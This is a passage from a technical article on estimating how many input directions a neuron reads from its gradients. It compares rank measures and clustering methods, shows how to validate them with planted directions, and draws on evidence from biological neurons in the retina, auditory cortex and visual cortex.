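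Checking the gradients one at a time makes a rare direction easier to find. For each scaled gradient, we compute the share of its squared length that lies outside the leading subspace. In this example the share is 1 for the rare gradient and 0 for all the others, so a single rare gradient stands out. If the common unit stays on, the rare gradient is w₁ + w₂, and its share is 1/2 when the two vectors are equally long. We can then look for more texts like the one that produced the outlier.

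### Near-duplicates and correlated inputs

Text collections contain many near-copies, such as software licenses and website menus. If every text in a sample appears ten times, 1,000 gradients contain only 100 independent examples, and the chance of missing the 0.1% direction rises from 37% to 90%. Copies also create false clusters, because their gradients are almost identical whatever directions the neuron responds to. To limit both problems, we can take at most one token per document and drop texts whose last 20 or so tokens match. We should remove duplicates by comparing texts, not gradients, since an ungated neuron gives parallel gradients even on different texts.

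Even distinct texts produce correlated inputs. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) reports that 50 directions account for 30% to 42% of the total squared length of the normalized inputs to attention in OLMo-2-1B, compared with 2.4% if it were spread evenly. If MLP inputs are similarly concentrated, the small changes normalization makes to a gradient's direction will also concentrate in a few directions and look more like real read directions.

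Correlation can also hide a direction. Suppose that, for the neuron from the second section that adds two ReLUs, both units are on for 98% of activating inputs and each is on alone for 1%. M then has eigenvalues of 1.97 along w₁ + w₂ and 0.01 along w₁ − w₂, so the neuron appears to have one direction. If the units were always on together, the gradient would always be w₁ + w₂, and no number of such texts would separate them. Texts that contain one feature without the other, such as river names without error messages, can help.

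### Effective rank

The exact rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small. Effective rank instead measures how evenly the total is spread over the eigenvalues. Let p_i be eigenvalue λ_i divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Two common versions are the participation ratio,

PR = 1 / Σ p_i² = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

and the entropy-based effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal r when r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For the two-ReLU neuron with independent units, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4. The participation ratio is 1/(9/16 + 1/16) = 1.60. The entropy of the shares is 0.562, which gives an effective rank of about 1.75.

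Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, use another measure, which they call a network's complexity. They fit networks to recordings from the human auditory cortex, stack the gradients for many moments of speech, and add up the normalized singular values. The table compares these measures and the stable rank for four sets of eigenvalues. For the last column, the largest singular value is scaled to one.

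| Eigenvalues | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank | Sum of singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1/3 (two ReLUs) | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| 3.10 and 1.19 (the gated neuron) | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 (a rare direction) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.9, and 1,000 of 0.0001 each | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.76 | 11.5 |

The last row resembles an ungated neuron whose gradients are taken through normalization, with a cosine of about 0.3 between its weight vector and each input. Its entropy-based rank rounds to three, although it has only one weight vector. In the rare-direction case, all four measures give about one, so none of them would reveal the rare direction.

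Scaling the gradients to length one also affects the result. For the two-ReLU neuron, the eigenvalues become 2/3 and 1/3, which raises the participation ratio from 1.60 to 1.80 and the entropy-based rank from 1.75 to 1.89. An effective rank is therefore useful for comparing neurons under the same choices, but rounding it to a whole number does not give a reliable count.

### Centering and signs

Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main dimensions of a data set, first subtracts the mean. With gradients, this can remove a read direction. If a neuron's gradient is w at every input, subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, so the rank drops from one to zero. If half the gradients are w₁ and half are w₂, only multiples of w₁ − w₂ remain, so the rank drops from two to one.

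For the neuron that adds two ReLUs, centering leaves the rank at two but lowers the eigenvalue along the sum from 1 to 1/9. The eigenvalue along the difference stays at 1/3, so the difference becomes the leading eigenvector. We should therefore leave the gradients uncentered when counting dimensions. Centering shows how the gradient varies around its average, which can be useful in an earlier layer, where the direct path adds the same large vector to every gradient and can hide the smaller contributions from upstream units.

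Reversing a gradient's sign doesn't change M, but it can change the result of most clustering methods. Flipping each gradient to have a positive dot product with the leading singular vector works for most gradients, but those nearly perpendicular to that vector get an arbitrary sign, which can split one cluster in two. Clustering the outer products ggᵀ is more reliable. For two gradients scaled to unit length, with cosine c between them, the squared distance between their outer products is 2 − 2c², which is zero for opposite vectors. Once the gradients are projected onto ten singular vectors, each outer product has only 100 entries. A cluster's direction is the top eigenvector of its average outer product.

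### K-means and the gap statistic

K-means starts with k centers, where the user has to choose k. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic for choosing it. Let W_k be the within-cluster dispersion for k clusters, which for k-means is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centers. W_k almost always falls as k grows, even if the data contain no clusters, so the method compares it with data that have none:

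Gap(k) = E[log W_k for reference data] − log W_k

The reference data usually come from a uniform distribution over a box enclosing the real data. The rule selects the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) − s, where s is the standard error of the simulation at k + 1. It can return k = 1, which is essential here because many neurons may have only one direction.

The choice of rule can change the count a lot. An example in R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* has gap values of 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8, 5 and 4 for one to eight clusters. With the example's standard errors, the original rule gives three clusters, while taking the highest gap gives six. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) reports that other researchers have found that the gap statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters and may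 fail when clusters differ in density. Gradient clusters will often differ in density, because some combinations of upstream units are much rarer than others.

The uniform box is also a poor reference for gradients. Suppose the scaled gradients of the gated neuron from the third section are spread evenly along the arc of 123 degrees, with no separate clusters. For a large sample, the gap is −0.16 for one cluster, −0.06 for two and 0.20 for three, and it keeps rising. The rule would therefore give several clusters for a neuron whose gradient direction varies continuously within a plane. The gap rises because the gradients lie on a curve while the reference points fill a rectangle, so dividing into more clusters reduces dispersion faster for the gradients than for the reference points.

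### Hierarchical clustering

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops when the smallest remaining distance exceeds a threshold, so the threshold determines the number of clusters. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.5 to group a neuron's strongest examples by their contribution vectors. The full tree of merges can show which groups are related.

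Besides the threshold, the user has to choose how to measure the distance between clusters. For the two-ReLU neuron, let the distance between two gradients be one minus the absolute value of their cosine. The distance from w₁ to w₂ is 1, and each is 0.29 from w₁ + w₂. Suppose the three groups are equally large and the threshold is 0.5. Single linkage and average linkage both start by merging w₁ + w₂ with one of the other two, say w₁. Single linkage, which uses the closest pair of points, then puts the distance to w₂ at 0.29 and merges everything into one cluster. Average linkage puts it at 0.65 and leaves two clusters. With a threshold of 0.2, both methods give three clusters.

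Average linkage with a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct number of directions, but only by accident, because one of its clusters combines w₁ with w₁ + w₂ and so has its center 22.5 degrees from w₁. An advantage of the threshold is that it is explicit. A distance of 0.29 corresponds to 45 degrees, and a reader can judge whether that is a sensible minimum.

### Density-based clustering

HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together and leaves isolated points unassigned. The user chooses a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. As *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains, the method first finds each point's core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbor for some chosen m. The mutual reachability distance between two points is the largest of their two core distances and the ordinary distance between them. If two gradients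 are 0.1 apart but the larger of their core distances is 0.4, their mutual reachability distance is 0.4. This keeps a few stray points from linking two dense groups into one cluster.

HDBSCAN then connects all the points in a tree with the smallest possible total distance and removes the links from longest to shortest, which splits the points into smaller and smaller groups. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) describes how a minimum cluster size simplifies this hierarchy. When a group splits and one part is smaller than the minimum, the method treats that part as points dropping out of the group, not as a new cluster. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, the software by default chooses among the remaining clusters by "excess of mass", which favors clusters that persist over a wide range of densities. The "leaf" option instead selects the clusters at the ends of the hierarchy's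 branches, which usually gives more and smaller clusters.

Bağcı and colleagues use the leaf option to split neurons by their contribution vectors. They usually set the minimum cluster size to 1,000, and in one setup they cluster each neuron's 400,000 strongest activations. A group that makes up less than 0.25% of those activations therefore cannot form a cluster, however distinct it is. In experiments with 60,000 activations, this minimum share is 1.7%.

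They also adjust these settings to get a desired number of subunits, so that they can compare their method with others of the same size. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the number of clusters partly a choice. Their quality scores don't determine the right setting either. When they lowered the minimum from 1,000 to 100, the images that activated each subunit became less similar to one another (the score fell from 62.7 to 58.0), but a single concept predicted each subunit's activity better (the score rose from 28.6 to 35.6).

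Results can also differ between runs on identical data. When Bağcı and colleagues ran HDBSCAN three times, the similarity between runs was 92%. HDBSCAN has no random starting point, but the accelerated software rounds numbers slightly differently each time, which causes the differences. They lower the similarity score when two runs split a neuron into different numbers of subunits, so some of the remaining 8% may reflect different counts.

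On the two-ReLU neuron, HDBSCAN should find three clusters if each is large enough. But it adapts to the scale of the data, so if an ungated neuron's gradients differ only by rounding error, it may find clusters in the error. K-means with the gap statistic has the same weakness. Whichever method we use, we should therefore merge clusters whose directions are less than a minimum angle apart, and the settings must allow a single cluster.

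### Held-out inputs and interventions

We test a subspace on gradients from held-out documents by computing the average share of their squared length that lies within it. If the share is 99% on the original documents and 80% on the held-out ones, the original sample was too small or too uniform.

To choose the number of clusters, *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005) proposes dividing the data into two halves and clustering each into k groups. For each cluster in the second half, we find the share of its pairs of points that the centers from the first half also place together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares, and the paper recommends the largest k for which it is above 0.8 or 0.9. Using the average instead could hide an extra cluster. If there are ten real clusters and we ask for eleven, one splits arbitrarily and nine stay intact,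 so the average would still be about 0.9.

In one of their examples, a hierarchical clustering of gene activity in 85 breast cancer patients shows four branches, labeled with cancer types from an earlier study. The prediction strength is only 0.53 for two clusters and 0.34 for four, so with this method the data don't reliably support even two. But high prediction strength doesn't prove that clusters are separate, because given enough gradients, k-means will cut the gated neuron's continuous arc in nearly the same places in both halves of the data.

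Requiring a direction to appear in both halves can also exclude rare ones. If each half has 1,000 inputs, a direction that affects the gradient on 0.1% of inputs appears in both halves with probability 0.40, in only one with probability 0.47 and in neither with probability 0.14. We should examine outliers that appear in only one half before discarding them as noise.

Interventions can distinguish a direction the neuron reads from a mixture of such directions. Suppose the two-ReLU neuron has w₁ · x = 2 and w₂ · x = −0.5, so its activity is 2. Removing the input's component along w₁ lowers the activity to 0, while removing the component along w₂ leaves it at 2. Swapping the two values reverses these effects. If clustering has reported w₁ + w₂ as a third direction, removing the component along it lowers the activity from 2 to 1.25 on both inputs. Removing the mixture therefore changes the activity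 on both groups of texts, whereas removing a real direction changes it on only one. The effects separate this cleanly only if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, because otherwise removing the component along one also changes the reading along the other.

To look for missing directions, we can keep the part of an input inside the subspace and replace the rest with the corresponding part of another text's input. If the neuron depends only on the part inside the subspace, its activity will not change. In the residual stream, we have to hold the normalization scale fixed, because replacing part of the vector can change its length. The test reveals a missing direction only if the replacement changes the input's component along that direction, so we should repeat the test with many texts.

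### Comparison with a one-direction neuron

We also need to test the procedure on a case with only one direction. Any ungated neuron works if the gradients are taken at the normalized MLP input, because those gradients must have rank one. Any other rank indicates an error in the code or a threshold that is too strict.

For gradients in the residual stream just before normalization, we can compare the neuron with a single linear reading of the normalized vector. For a gated neuron, a natural choice is its own gate reading, g · h. We differentiate this reading on the same texts. Because it has only one read direction, any eigenvalues or clusters beyond the first come from normalization. We repeat this for many samples and accept a further eigenvalue of the neuron only if it exceeds the reading's second eigenvalue in 95% of them. We should also repeat the comparison with i · h, which may have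 a different cosine with the inputs. This comparison uses real texts with all their correlations, unlike the gap statistic, which uses a uniform box.

An earlier layer is harder because attention and upstream units create context-dependent directions that are a real part of the neuron's computation. A more useful baseline there is the same neuron on ordinary text. A cluster that appears only on texts about rivers may have something to do with rivers, but one that also appears on random text probably reflects a general feature of the model. *Calibrated concept profiles* uses this kind of baseline, measuring how neurons in code models behave on ordinary code before assessing their response to a concept.

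Bağcı and colleagues used a different control, dividing each neuron's weights into random groups instead of groups based on clusters. The images that activated the resulting subunits scored 35.7 for similarity, about the same as the undivided neurons' 36.2, while clustering raised the score to 64.9. So the improvement came from the clusters, not just from having more units. But a random split doesn't test whether the number of clusters is right.

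### A test with planted directions

A more direct test is to build artificial neurons with known directions. The following design is an illustration. Take the vectors s that a real model produces in an earlier layer on the sampled texts, and define

f(s) = Σ_k a_k ReLU(u_k · s − b_k)

We choose the directions u_k, their weights a_k and the thresholds b_k. A higher threshold makes a unit active less often, so we can plant directions that matter for 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% of activating inputs. The inputs are real, so they include the correlations and near-duplicates of ordinary text. The person who runs the procedure should not know which directions we planted.

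A reported direction counts as a false positive if it is more than 15 degrees from every planted one, and a planted direction counts as missed if no reported direction is within 15 degrees of it. The table lists neurons we use to test for different errors. Its last two columns give the expected result when we treat opposite vectors as the same direction.

| Planted neuron | Directions | Rank | Clusters |
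|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, read after normalization | 1 | up to the number of texts | one or more |
| Two perpendicular directions, independently active | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two directions, always active together | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two directions, one on 0.1% of inputs | 2 | 1 or 2 | usually 1 |
| A gated neuron | 2 | 2 | depends on the method |

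The first neuron tests for false positives from normalization. The second should produce a false cluster at w₁ + w₂, 45 degrees from both planted directions. A good procedure would identify this cluster as a sum, because subtracting w₁ from its gradient gives w₂. The subtraction must use the original gradients, because scaling them to length one first makes the difference point 22.5 degrees away from w₂. The third neuron tests whether the researcher looks beyond the sampled texts, and the fifth tests whether the procedure examines outliers.

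We should also vary the angle between planted directions to find the smallest one the procedure can resolve. Each setting needs many artificial neurons, because even if 100 neurons produce no false positives, the true share of neurons with a false positive could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

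## Evidence from biological neurons

Researchers cannot run a backward pass through a living neuron and rarely know its input weights, so they present stimuli, record the responses and infer which inputs affect the neuron. Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so activity here means the rate or probability of spiking. The input space is usually the stimulus, such as the pixels of an image. A gradient with respect to the stimulus depends on all the processing between the eye or ear and the neuron, so it resembles a language-model neuron's gradient with respect to a much earlier layer.

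### Finding the subspace from spikes

The simplest method is to present random noise and average the stimuli that came just before a spike. If the noise is Gaussian and white (its coordinates are independent and have equal variance), this spike-triggered average points along the neuron's average gradient, by Stein's lemma. For a neuron with one read direction, the average normally gives that direction. But it can't reveal a second direction, and it is zero for a neuron whose rate is abs(w · x), because the slopes on the two sides cancel.

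Spike-triggered covariance also uses the spread of those stimuli. Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek (2002), in *Computation in a single neuron*, explain how it measures the dimension of the subspace. Let C_spike be the covariance matrix of the stimuli that precede spikes and C_prior that of all stimuli. The method computes the eigenvalues of

ΔC = C_spike − C_prior

Suppose the probability of a spike depends only on the stimulus's components in a K-dimensional subspace, as in the multi-index model. In white Gaussian noise, components along perpendicular directions are independent, so a spike carries no information about the components outside the subspace. Their variance before a spike is the same as at any other time, and they stay uncorrelated with the components inside it. ΔC is therefore zero outside the subspace and has at most K nonzero eigenvalues. Normally it has exactly K, because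 only a symmetry or an unlikely coincidence would make an eigenvalue within the subspace zero.

We can apply this to the neuron from the second section that adds two ReLUs, treating its activity as a firing rate. ΔC has the eigenvalue −0.29 along w₁ + w₂ and 0.5 along w₁ − w₂. The negative eigenvalue means that the stimuli before spikes vary less than usual along that direction. Two nonzero eigenvalues is the correct dimension, but the eigenvectors are again the sum and difference of the read directions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that the eigenvectors span the subspace without forming a preferred coordinate system within it. With r for the firing rate and r̄ for its mean, applying Stein's lemma twice shows why:

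ΔC = E[∇²r]/r̄ − E[∇r] E[∇r]ᵀ/r̄²

ΔC contains only averages of the first and second derivatives. The individual gradients, which could have separated w₁ from w₂, are no longer available.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested the method on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of four differential equations that describe how currents through a neuron's membrane produce a spike. They injected a random current and treated stretches of 200 samples as the stimulus. They used only spikes that followed at least 60 milliseconds of silence, to keep earlier spikes from affecting the result. This restriction made the stimuli non-Gaussian and added eigenvectors related to the silence. With 80,000 spikes, the eigenvalues fell off without a clear gap between large and small ones. They had to sort the eigenvectors by how much of their energy lay in the silent period, and found that the first and fourth were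 related to the spike. Two weaker eigenvectors emerged as the number of spikes grew.

The two leading directions captured up to 75% of the information the current carries about spike timing. To find the rest, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divided the stimuli into eight groups by their component along the spike-triggered average, then averaged each group separately. The eight averages varied along at least four further directions. Describing the stimuli as lying on a curved two-dimensional surface captured about 90% of the information, at a finer time resolution. The simulated neuron therefore depends mainly on two quantities, but they aren't dot products with two fixed vectors. Rank is the number of linear dimensions, so it should be at least five for this neuron.

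### Natural stimuli

The eigenvalue argument doesn't hold for natural images and sounds, which are far from Gaussian. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, replace it with a search for maximally informative dimensions. For a candidate vector v, they compare the distribution of dot products x = s · v over all stimuli s with the distribution over the stimuli that precede spikes:

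I(v) = ∫ P(x | spike) log₂ [P(x | spike) / P(x)] dx

*I* is the information that one spike carries about the dot product of the stimulus and a candidate vector. It can't exceed the total information per spike, which researchers can estimate separately by repeating the same stimuli. The method first maximizes *I* over one vector. If the result falls short of the total by more than sampling error, the method maximizes over two vectors together, then three, and so on. The estimated dimension is the number of vectors at which the information stops rising.

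Information maximization was tested on simulated visual neurons that responded to 30 × 30 patches of photographs. The first neuron imitated a simple cell, which responds to light and dark stripes at a particular orientation and position, and had one read direction. The standard correction of the spike-triggered average gave a vector whose cosine with the true direction was only 0.14, even with noise and sampling error removed. Maximizing information over about 50,000 spikes gave a cosine of 0.92.

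A complex cell responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. The simulated version had two filters and fired when the absolute value of either filter's dot product with the image passed a threshold. One vector recovered about 60% of the information, but natural images are so strongly correlated that even a random vector had a good chance of reaching 60%. Two vectors recovered about 90%, which matched the true pair to within the noise, so the search stopped at two. The recovered vectors were rotated relative to the true ones, but Sharpee and colleagues point out that any set of vectors spanning the same subspace is equally valid.

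Both methods therefore estimate the dimension of the subspace, not the number of separate directions. The maximally informative dimensions method also becomes less practical as the number of vectors grows. Sharpee and colleagues expected their version to be most useful for about ten vectors or fewer.

### Networks fitted to the human auditory cortex

Unlike these methods, a fitted network provides a separate gradient for every stimulus. Keshishian and colleagues recorded from five epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, as they listened to 30 minutes of stories. The analysis covered 97 sites that responded to speech, with 50 in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly nonprimary. The researchers measured the strength of electrical activity at 70 to 150 Hz, which reflects the firing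 of many neurons near the electrode, so each "neuron" in this study is a small population.

For each site, they trained a convolutional network to predict the response from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound, represented as 32 frequency bands at 40 time steps. The network predicted the response better than a linear model at 87 of the 97 sites, and the improvement was larger in the nonprimary area. Its hidden layers used ReLU units without biases, so the gradient times the input equals the output minus the last unit's bias. They computed the gradient, a vector of 1,280 numbers, at each moment of 40 seconds of speech not used in training.

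When they looked through the gradients, they saw three kinds of change and devised a measure for each:

- **Gain.** The gradient keeps its pattern but gets longer or shorter. The measure is the standard deviation of the gradient's magnitude over time.
- **Timing.** The gradient keeps its pattern, but the pattern moves to a longer delay as time passes, so the site goes on responding to a sound that has already ended. To measure this, they compared each gradient with the one n steps later, with and without shifting the later one back by n steps. The measure is the largest n for which shifting significantly improved the match.
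- **Shape.** The pattern itself changes. They shifted every gradient in time to match the average gradient as well as possible, then computed the complexity again. (Complexity is the sum of the singular values of the stacked gradients, with the largest scaled to one.)

| Average over sites | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 41.0 | 59.7 |
| Gain change | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |
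| Duration of timing shifts | 101 ms | 157 ms |
| Complexity after time alignment | 38.8 | 46.8 |

The difference in gain was not significant, but the other three differences were significant. Aligning the gradients in time reduced the difference in complexity between the two areas from 18.7 to 8.0, so more than half of the original difference came from the same patterns appearing at different delays.

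Keshishian and colleagues then clustered the aligned gradients with k-means, using correlation as the similarity measure, and chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic. Although complexity averaged 41.0 and 59.7 in the two areas, 84.9% of sites had a single main cluster. The number of main clusters per site ranged from 1 to 6, with a mean of 1.43.

### Why the spectrum and the clusters disagree

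Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Suppose a site's gradient is a single click-like pattern that appears equally often at each of 15 delays, and the shifted copies don't overlap. The copies are then perpendicular vectors, so the complexity is 15. After alignment they are identical, so the complexity is 1. The clustering used only aligned gradients, and correlation ignores gain, so the cluster count depends only on shape.

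But complexity stayed high after alignment, at 38.8 and 46.8, mainly because it adds up many small contributions. As in the earlier comparison of rank measures, a thousand tiny eigenvalues can together add far more to this sum than the largest one does, so a complexity of 40 does not mean that a site has 40 filters.

A single cluster also does not mean that the gradients are nearly parallel. With 1,280 singular values and a complexity of 38.8, the leading direction can account for at most 47% of the gradients' total squared length. For a complexity of 46.8, the limit is 38%. The rest must be spread over many directions.

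Such gradients can form one cluster if, for example, each is the sum of a shared pattern and a variation of the same length, with every variation perpendicular to the shared pattern and to the other variations. Any two gradients then have a cosine of 0.5. All the gradients are equally far apart, so dividing them into groups barely reduces the distances within groups, and the gap statistic should give one cluster. The rank still rises with every new gradient until it reaches the dimension of the space, because the spectrum measures any kind of spread, whereas clustering detects only gaps between groups.

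Some of the spread may also come from errors in fitting the networks. Keshishian and colleagues estimated that doubling the training data would reduce the prediction error by about 11%, so the amount of data still limited the fits. To reduce this problem, they fitted 20 networks per site, each leaving out a different twentieth of the training data, and averaged their gradients. They also found that the three measures were highly consistent across networks trained from different random starting weights. Averaging reduces random error but can't remove errors that all the networks share. Complexity is therefore more useful for comparing the two areas than for counting directions at any one site.

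### Measuring gradients in a living retina

Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) measured gradients directly in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*. They recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, in isolated mouse and axolotl retinas. An ON cell fires more when its part of the image gets brighter, and an OFF cell fires more when its part gets darker.

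The researchers flashed the same photograph many times, each time with a different faint checkerboard on top. They averaged the checkerboards, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. This average is proportional to the gradient because, for a small pattern δ added to the photograph X, the response is roughly r(X) + g · δ, where g is the gradient at X. If each square of δ is randomly +a or −a, the average of δ times the response is a²g. The checkerboards changed the firing rate by about 1.5 spikes per second in cells that responded well, so the result is an average slope over a small neighborhood of the photograph, not the exact gradient at it.

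About 14% of mouse cells and 17% of axolotl cells reversed polarity between photographs, firing more when their part of one image got brighter but when their part of another got darker. These figures are probably too low, because each mouse retina was tested with only seven or eight photographs. When Goldin and colleagues used a fitted network to predict gradients for 2,910 photographs, they found predicted reversals in 54% of the modeled mouse cells.

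The gradient of a neuron with only one read direction can still reverse if the neuron's response, like GELU, first falls and then rises along that direction. But the gradient would always lie on the same line. In some cells the measured gradient also moved to a different part of the image, which a single read direction can't produce.

The network had two layers, with four filters in the first. Goldin and colleagues trained it only on responses to unaltered photographs, yet it predicted the measured gradients of reversing cells much better than a model with one filter and an increasing output function. The one-filter model gives the same gradient pattern for every photograph, so it could not reproduce the reversals. Predicting gradients is a stricter test of a fitted network than predicting more responses of the kind it was trained on.

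### Blocking one pathway

The trained filters resembled the two kinds of bipolar cells that feed ganglion cells: ON cells, which are excited by light, and OFF cells, which are excited by darkness. In the model, reversing cells combined both kinds of filters, and removing the ON filters stopped the reversals. To test this in the retina, Goldin and colleagues applied L-AP4, a drug that blocks the signal from the light receptors to the ON bipolar cells. In the 26 reversing cells they tested, 4% of the ON gradients remained, compared with 26% of the OFF gradients.

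If the cell had a single pathway whose sign depended on the image, blocking it should have removed both ON and OFF gradients. The selective loss instead suggests that the two kinds come from separate pathways and that the photograph determines which pathway dominates. The evidence is imperfect because about three quarters of the OFF gradients also disappeared. Goldin and colleagues attribute this to the retina losing sensitivity over many hours of recording. That decline should affect ON and OFF gradients about equally, but 26% of OFF gradients remained compared with 4% of ON gradients, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

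Gradients show that a cell's sensitivity changes, but many different circuits can produce the same changes, so gradients alone can't identify the circuit. The drug experiment links a direction to a physical pathway by blocking the pathway and checking which gradients disappear. It doesn't give the number of read directions, since each pathway combines many bipolar cells at different positions.

### Cells that a few filters cannot describe

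For each modeled cell, Goldin and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the network's predicted gradients for the 2,910 photographs. Two components explained 87% of the variance on average. They plotted each photograph as a point in the plane of those components, with its gradient as an arrow. The arrows all pointed the same way for some cells, but for reversing cells they pointed outward from a central point in every direction.

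Arrows like these are what one would expect from a cell that measures local contrast, with a response proportional to

Σ_j a_j (l_j − l₀)²

Here l_j is the brightness of pixel j, l₀ is a fixed gray level, and the weights a_j are largest at the center of the receptive field. The derivative with respect to l_j is 2a_j(l_j − l₀). The gradient is therefore the photograph, measured relative to gray and weighted by the receptive field. Making bright areas brighter or dark areas darker increases the response.

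On this basis, Goldin and colleagues argue that some cells cannot be described by a few filters that each apply to one region of stimuli. The gradient changes continuously with the image, so any list of filters would be incomplete. The contrast formula is a weighted sum of squares, like the function in the second section whose gradients formed no clusters and whose number of directions was undetermined. Their argument is compatible with the 87% figure because a two-dimensional plane contains infinitely many directions. The formula has one dimension for every pixel in the receptive field, but two components probably suffice for photographs because neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness.

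The contrast model approximates mouse cells well, explaining 48% of the variance in their responses to new photographs, compared with 58% for the network. For axolotl cells, the figures were 46% and 74%, so contrast leaves out much of what those cells compute. Goldin and colleagues also showed mouse retinas photographic negatives, which should reverse a pure contrast detector's gradient every time. The gradient reliably reversed in 57% of the reversing cells.

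### Receptive fields that change with context

Responses in the visual system also depend on what neighboring neurons are doing. In the standard model, called divisive normalization, each neuron's filtered input is divided by a weighted sum of its neighbors' inputs. Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues (2018), in *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models*, derive the Jacobian of such models and use it to define a receptive field that depends on the stimulus. In the simplest case, where all the filtered inputs are positive and no exponents apply, neuron k has the gradient

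∇r_k = (1/D_k) [w_k − r_k Σ_j H_kj w_j]

where r_k is the neuron's response, D_k is the divisor, w_j is neuron j's filter, and H_kj is the strength with which neuron j suppresses neuron k. The stronger the response, the more the gradient turns away from the neuron's own filter. The effect is similar to that of layer normalization, except that here the neighbors' filters are real inputs to the computation. In this simplest case, the suppression enters through one fixed vector, Σ_j H_kj w_j, so the neuron has at most two read directions, however many neighbors suppress it. If the formula raises the filtered inputs to a power such as two, each neighbor's filter gets a weight that depends on the stimulus, and the gradients can span as many dimensions as there are filters involved.

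Suppression also matters for the choice of stimuli. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports visual neurons that one feature excites and a different feature suppresses below their resting activity. These features were consistent across independently trained models with different architectures. If a neuron had only one read direction and its response always rose along it, the most suppressive image would be the negative of the most exciting one. A suppressive feature that is not this negative therefore indicates another direction, which sampling only strong responses could miss. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* raises a similar concern about gradient-based maps of auditory neurons and proposes computing them after different preceding sounds.

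### Invariances

An invariance is a set of stimuli across which a neuron's response barely changes. Gradients show which changes to the stimulus affect the response, and they are perpendicular to any path along which the response stays constant.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, searched for invariances using "digital twins", networks trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to new stimuli. For each neuron, they first found the image that most excited its model. They then generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the maximum response in the model. When they showed these images to the same mice, the real neurons responded at 75% of the level for the best image, compared with at least 85% in the model. Other images that differed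 just as much from the best one, but in random directions, produced much weaker responses.

Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one that responded only to a fixed pattern and one that responded to almost any patch of a particular texture. A neuron like this probably reads many directions, because it has to recognize the texture in many positions. The researchers computed how much each neuron's 20 images differed, since the number of images was fixed and couldn't show how many directions a neuron reads. Across 10,228 neurons, the values formed a continuous range between those of simulated simple and complex cells, without separating into two types.

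Ding and colleagues also found, in a data set that includes a map of the connections between neurons, that neurons tended to be more invariant than the neurons that provided their input. This would make sense if each neuron combines several inputs with different preferences, as the river neuron does.

A finite set of images can also misrepresent a continuous invariance. Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, note that two images that excite the same neuron equally can end up in different clusters. They therefore trained a second network to turn a position on a circle into an image, so that moving around the circle gives a continuous series of images that all excite the neuron as strongly as possible. For a complex cell, this series is a striped pattern whose light and dark bands gradually shift. The method always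 represents an invariance as a one-dimensional loop, so it can't determine how many dimensions the invariance has.

To compare neurons, Bashiri and colleagues moved, rotated and rescaled one neuron's series to excite a second neuron as much as possible. The result can depend on which neuron's series is used. A simple cell's preferred pattern excites a complex cell fully, but most of the complex cell's series does not excite the simple cell. In models of neurons from the macaque visual cortex, this comparison revealed several groups of neurons with similar invariances, including simple and complex cells. It did not cluster the inputs to a single neuron.

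### What a fitted model's gradient says about the cell

A fitted model's gradient predicts how much the cell's response will change if the stimulus changes slightly in a given direction. A model can predict responses well and still have an inaccurate gradient. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1,000 u · x) to a model, for a unit vector u, changes each prediction by at most 0.01 but changes the slope along u by up to 10.

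The stimuli can also leave the gradient undetermined. If u · x has the same value for every training stimulus, we can add any multiple of u to the model's gradient without changing how well it fits the data. Natural images vary little in their finest details, so recordings with natural images constrain the gradient only weakly in those directions. The model's gradient there depends largely on its architecture and training. The rank of a fitted model's gradients can therefore count dimensions that come from the model rather than the cell. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) makes the same point about invariances, which are only as accurate as the digital twin used to find them.

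The best check is to measure some gradients on the cell, as Goldin and colleagues did. If two measured gradients differ in pattern by more than noise can explain, the cell responds to at least two dimensions of the stimulus under any model. Once a model has correctly predicted such measurements, it is reasonable to use it to estimate gradients for thousands of similar stimuli that there isn't time to test experimentally.

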